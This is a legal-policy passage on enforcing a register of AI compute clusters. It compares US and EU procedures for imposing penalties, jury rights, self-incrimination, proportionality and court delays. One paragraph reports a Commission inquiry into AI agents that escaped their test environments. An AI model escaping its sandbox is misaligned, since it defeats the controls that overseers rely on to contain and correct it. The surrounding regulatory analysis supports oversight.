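Ayres and Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulators should usually begin with persuasion and escalate when a company doesn't respond. Companies take a mild measure more seriously if they know that a severe one comes next. Having several intermediate steps also spares an agency from choosing between sending a letter and ruining the company, a problem the ZTE order illustrates.

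Starting with the mildest penalty and escalating works badly against concealment, because a company that has hidden a cluster for two years has already had eight chances to comply. The first penalty should therefore depend on what the company did. The table shows one possible scheme, which would apply in addition to any fine.

| What the agency finds | First step | If the operator resists or repeats the breach |
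|---|---|---|
| A late or careless declaration | Warning with a deadline | Court order, with a daily fine for ignoring it |
| Records too poor to check | Outside administrator | Exclusion from public contracts |
| A deliberately hidden cluster | Fast links cut, ban on new chips, investigation of the officer who signed | Power off and hardware sealed |
| A hidden cluster used for forbidden training | Power off at once, prosecution | Confiscation of the chips |

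State-owned operators remain hard to penalize. A government that told its own company to hide a cluster won't prosecute the chief executive or send in an administrator, and at Lingen even the choice of administrators needed Germany's consent. Other states could still refuse to sell the company chips, if they make the chips and can agree to stop selling them.

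## How a penalty is imposed and challenged

An agency that can prove an operator hid a cluster still has to impose a penalty that survives a challenge. A very rich company can afford to fight a fine for ten years. Delaying a $10 billion payment by just one year would save it about $900 million at a 10% discount rate, far more than it would spend on lawyers.

### The American route for chemical declarations

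A case under the American chemical weapons act begins when the Commerce Department's export enforcement office asks the Secretary of State to act. The Secretary sends the company a notice describing the alleged violation and the proposed penalty. According to eCFR, the company has 15 days from the date of the notice to request a hearing and another 30 days to answer. Any allegation it doesn't deny counts as admitted. If it does nothing, the Secretary signs the order and the company can't appeal.

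A company that requests a hearing goes before an administrative law judge, who works for the executive branch and decides the case without a jury. Either side then has seven days to ask the Secretary to review the decision, and the Secretary has three days to accept or decline. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (1998) makes the judge's decision final after 30 days unless the Secretary changes it. The company then has 30 days to appeal to a federal court of appeals. If it loses and still doesn't pay, the government sues to collect the penalty with interest, and the court in that suit can't reconsider whether the penalty was justified.

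The deadlines outside the hearing add up to 105 days, so the hearing and the courts would take up most of the time in a contested case. The 15-day limit is harder on a small operator, which might overlook the letter, than on a company with hundreds of lawyers.

### When a jury has to decide

Recent cases make it doubtful that an American agency could use this route for large fines. The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves the right to a jury in "suits at common law", the kind of case that English courts of law traditionally heard. The SEC accused George Jarkesy, who had launched two investment funds, of misleading investors. It tried the case before its own judge and fined him and his firm $300,000. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that he was entitled to a jury, because only courts of law could traditionally enforce a civil penalty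 designed to punish or deter, and because securities fraud closely resembles the common-law offence of fraud.

The Court recognises an exception for "public rights", matters such as immigration and parts of customs law that Congress can leave to an agency. It also distinguished *Atlas Roofing* (1977), where it had let an agency fine employers over workplace safety because the common law had no such offence. The common law had no duty to declare a compute cluster either, but a false declaration closely resembles fraud. A court might therefore let the agency fine an operator for failing to declare a cluster, but require a jury if the operator made a false declaration. The agency could also argue that a treaty register concerns foreign commerce, which the Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* lists among the public rights, but that argument would be weak for a cluster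 in Texas whose owner bought the chips from an American company.

The chemical weapons act has the features that troubled the Court in *Jarkesy*. Orders under the act are binding, and the government can deduct a penalty from money it owes the company, much as the SEC could deduct one from a tax refund. The law firm Miller & Chevalier thinks *Jarkesy* could also limit penalties for breaking sanctions and export controls.

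Two telecom cases have since shown how an agency can keep a role in setting fines. In 2018, news reports revealed that a Missouri sheriff had obtained people's phone locations by uploading irrelevant documents to a service that used data from mobile carriers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) notified the carriers of proposed penalties in 2020. In 2024 it ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million. Both companies paid, then challenged the orders under the Seventh Amendment. One appeals court cancelled AT&T's penalty, and another upheld Verizon's.

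The US Supreme Court ruled for the FCC in both cases, by eight votes to one, in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* on 4 June 2026. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the FCC's orders had never obliged the carriers to pay. The FCC can't seize a company's assets, charge interest on an unpaid penalty or use the order against the company in other proceedings. To collect the money, the Justice Department must sue within five years and prove the whole case again to a jury. Justice Thomas agreed about the jury but would have granted the carriers a refund because they had paid believing they had to.

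An American agency could therefore investigate an operator, publish its findings and propose a fine, but it would probably need a jury's verdict before it could collect anything. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggests that more companies may now refuse to pay and wait for the government to sue. An operator that had hidden a cluster would benefit from waiting, because it would keep its money for years without owing interest. The Justice Department might also decline to sue, perhaps because the operator was important to the army.

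Congress could reduce the second risk by letting the agency bring its own suits. It could also let the company choose between the agency's judge and a jury, an option the Congressional Research Service discusses. A small operator might prefer the agency's cheaper hearing, but a very rich company would probably choose whichever took longer. The implementing act should therefore set a deadline for filing suit that is much shorter than five years.

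### How the European Commission fines a model provider

In the EU, the European Commission decides on a penalty, and the courts then have full power to correct its decision. Under the AI Act, a case against a provider of a general-purpose model usually starts with a request for information. *Article 91* requires each request to state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete reply. The provider's lawyers may answer, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

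The rules for AI systems, which the Commission's AI Office also supervises in some cases, include a weaker "simple" request. According to Mondaq, a company may ignore such a request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. A register of clusters should use only binding requests, because a company with something to hide would ignore a simple one.

On 6 November 2026, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from their test environments. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said the Commission always requests information first and could then open investigations.

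If the answers point to a violation, the Commission can open formal proceedings. In urgent cases, it can act even earlier. The procedural regulation it adopted in July 2026 allows interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if the company appears at first sight to have broken the law. A similar power over clusters would let an agency cut the fast links between servers while it prepared its case.

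The Commission must then send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, which it can extend if the company gives good reasons. The reply can't exceed 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each (roughly 40,000 words in total), excluding annexes of evidence. These limits would stop a company from overwhelming a small agency with paperwork.

Once the company has the preliminary findings, it can ask to see the evidence. The Commission gives it the documents mentioned in the findings, with other companies' secrets blacked out. A few named outside lawyers and experts can normally see the documents on file without redactions, except for the authorities' internal papers, but they may not show them to the company. This would work well for a register of clusters, because the evidence against one operator could include a chip maker's sales to all of that operator's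 rivals. An American jury would have to see the same evidence, and the judge would decide how much of it to keep from the public.

After considering the reply, the Commission either closes the case or imposes a fine. It can reopen a closed case if its decision to close relied on false or incomplete information. The company can challenge a fine before the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it under the European Commission's text of Article 101. The power to increase a fine should discourage hopeless appeals, but the courts have rarely used similar powers in competition cases.

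### Administrative fines that count as criminal

A fine that national law calls "administrative" can still count as criminal under European human rights law, which affects the company's rights. The European Court of Human Rights applies three criteria from *Engel* (1976): how national law classifies the offence, what kind of offence it is, and how severe the penalty could be. In *Menarini* (2011), the court treated a €6 million Italian competition fine as criminal because its purpose was to punish and deter. A $12 billion fine for hiding a cluster would almost certainly be treated as criminal too.

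The company would then be entitled to the presumption of innocence, time to prepare a defence and a decision within a reasonable time. The legislature also couldn't apply a new, higher fine to concealment that had ended before the law changed. The agency could still impose the fine itself, as long as an independent court could afterwards review the facts, the law and the amount. Menarini lost its case because the Italian courts had that power. An implementing act that let judges check only whether the agency had behaved reasonably would probably fall short of this requirement.

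The presumption of innocence allows the law to presume some things against a defendant. In *Salabiaku* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a French rule that presumed people who carried prohibited goods through customs to be smugglers, because the French courts had still weighed the evidence and the defendant could contest the presumption. A presumption against operators that keep inspectors out would probably be acceptable on the same terms.

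### Whether a declaration forces self-incrimination

A company with smuggled chips would have a weak case for challenging a compulsory declaration on the ground that it must either lie or confess. In the United States, companies have had no Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906). In *Braswell* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a man who ran two companies had to hand over their records even if the records incriminated him. Prosecutors could use the records but couldn't tell a jury that he personally had produced them.

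A company also can't avoid answering by giving the task to someone who would incriminate himself. The Supreme Court said in *Kordel* (1970) that the company must appoint someone who can answer without incriminating himself. So if a chief executive refused to certify a declaration for fear of prosecution, the company would still have to file one.

People who own clusters in their own names have more protection, but the required-records rule limits it. In *Shapiro* (1948), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use sales records that wartime price controls had required a fruit wholesaler to keep. Later cases confined the rule to records that are required mainly for regulation, that people in the business usually keep, and that have some public character. Inventories of AI chips would probably meet these conditions.

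In *Marchetti* (1968), by contrast, the Court refused to let the government punish a man for failing to register as a gambler, because gambling was illegal almost everywhere and the tax authorities passed the registrations to prosecutors. Running a data centre is legal, so a register of clusters is closer to the fruit wholesaler's accounts, but a form asking whether a company had carried out forbidden training runs would be closer to the gambling register. The declaration should therefore cover only locations, chips and networks, and leave questions about training to a separate inquiry.

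EU law gives companies a narrow right to refuse to answer investigators' questions. In *Orkem* (1989), the European Commission had sent a French chemical company questions about a suspected cartel among plastics producers. The Court of Justice held that the Commission could demand facts and existing documents, even if they helped to prove a violation, but couldn't make the company admit one. It struck out questions about the purpose of the companies' actions. An agency could therefore require an operator to say how many chips a building held and when they arrived, but probably not to explain why it had hidden them.

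In the EU, individuals can refuse to answer more questions than companies can. In *DB v Consob* (2021), Italy's financial regulator had fined a man €50,000 for not answering questions about his suspected insider dealing. The Court of Justice held that a person may stay silent if the answers could establish his own liability for an offence with criminal-type penalties, and it declined to apply the *Orkem* rule to individuals. The agency would do best to get the facts from the company and interview engineers under a promise not to use their answers against them. It would be a mistake to give the same promise to the executive who decided to hide the cluster.

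### Limits on the amount

The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, and the leading case, *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), concerned a failure to declare cash. Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the United States with $357,144 without reporting it. The money was lawfully obtained, and he wanted to use it to repay a debt. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that confiscating all of it would be "grossly disproportional" to the offence. The maximum fine under the federal sentencing guidelines was $5,000, and the only harm was that the government didn't know the money was leaving.

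A company facing a $10 billion fine would certainly cite the case, since the fine would be about 2.7 times the price of its hidden chips. The agency could respond that a hidden cluster can do more harm than undeclared cash, as it would if the company cited the EU case *Chmielewski*. The Court treated the $5,000 maximum fine as a sign that the offence wasn't serious, which would be harder to say of an offence for which Congress had authorised fines in the billions.

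Courts haven't settled whether the Excessive Fines Clause protects companies, or how it applies to civil penalties for missing reports. Two federal appeals courts disagree about whether penalties for unreported foreign bank accounts count as fines under the clause. One ruled in 2022 that a $2.1 million penalty wasn't a fine. The other ruled in 2024 that such penalties are fines, but removed only $300,000 from a total of more than $12 million.

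The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires penalties to be proportionate to the offence, and Article 101 of the AI Act requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The courts accept that deterring a very large company takes a larger fine. In *Showa Denko* (2006), the Court of Justice let the Commission increase a cartel member's fine because of its worldwide turnover. A fine of ten times the gain, justified by a one-in-ten chance of detection, would extend that reasoning much further. The legislature should include this justification in the act so that the agency doesn't have to defend it for the first time in court.

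### Punishing the same concealment twice

A company that hides a cluster could face both an agency fine and criminal prosecution. The American chemical weapons act allows a criminal penalty "in addition to or in lieu of" a civil one. The ban on double jeopardy is unlikely to prevent this. In *Hudson* (1997), the Supreme Court let prosecutors charge three Oklahoma bankers who had already paid civil penalties for the same conduct, because the ban applies only to a second criminal punishment.

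European law is stricter because it may count the administrative fine as criminal. In *bpost* (2022), Belgium's postal regulator fined the postal company €2.3 million over its discounts, and the competition authority later fined it €37.4 million. The Court of Justice said two such proceedings are acceptable if the law makes them foreseeable, the authorities coordinate and act close together in time, and the total penalty fits the offence. An implementing act could meet these conditions by naming a lead agency and requiring the second authority to subtract the first penalty from its own. A company that hid a cluster and then used it for forbidden training would have committed two different offences, so a separate penalty for each should cause less difficulty.

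### Delays and reductions

The SEC took seven years to produce its order against Jarkesy, and four years later the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC had used the wrong procedure. The Supreme Court decided the telecom cases eight years after the first news reports. The table lists eight large fines that the European Commission imposed on technology companies in competition cases, and what happened to each fine in court.

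| Company and year of fine | Fine | Result in court | Years from fine to ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2004 | €497 million | Upheld | 3.5 |
| Microsoft, 2008 | €899 million | Cut to €860 million | 4.3 |
| Intel, 2009 | €1.06 billion | Cancelled | 15.4 |
| Google, 2017 (Shopping) | €2.42 billion | Upheld | 7.2 |
| Qualcomm, 2018 | €997 million | Cancelled | 4.4 |
| Google, 2018 (Android) | €4.34 billion | Cut to €4.125 billion | 4.2 |
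| Google, 2019 (AdSense) | €1.49 billion | Cancelled | 5.5 |
| Qualcomm, 2019 | €242 million | Cut to €239 million | 5.2 |

The courts reduced or cancelled six of the eight fines, leaving €8.1 billion of a total of about €12 billion, or 68%. The median case took about five years from the Commission's decision, not counting the investigation before it. These eight fines aren't representative of all EU fines, because companies fight hardest over the biggest ones, but a fine for hiding a cluster would be one of the biggest. The Commission also replaced Intel's original fine with a smaller one of €376 million in 2023, which the General Court cut to €237 million in December 2025.

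In the standing example, the company needs to expect a fine of $10 billion when the chance of detection is one in ten. If it expects the courts to leave only 68% of any fine in place, the agency has to impose $14.7 billion. If the company also pays five years late without interest, the figure rises to $23.7 billion. The first amount is just below four times the price of the hidden chips, and the second is nearly 6% of the company's turnover.

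Interest is therefore worth $9 billion to the agency in this example. In the EU, a company that appeals must normally pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. If it provides a guarantee and loses, it owes interest. An American agency that followed the FCC's model couldn't charge interest on its own order. But once a jury had found a violation, Congress could let the court add interest from the date of the missed declaration. This should be legally safe because the court, not the agency, would create the debt.

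Cases about undeclared clusters might also be simpler than those in the table. The Intel case turned largely on whether its discounts could have shut out an equally efficient competitor. In a case about an undeclared cluster, an agency with access to the data centre can count the chips. When Facebook gave false information about WhatsApp accounts, the Commission fined it less than nine months after WhatsApp announced that it might link them to Facebook accounts. But even a simple case can fail if the agency is careless. The General Court cancelled Qualcomm's €997 million fine partly because the Commission hadn't kept proper records of its meetings with other companies.
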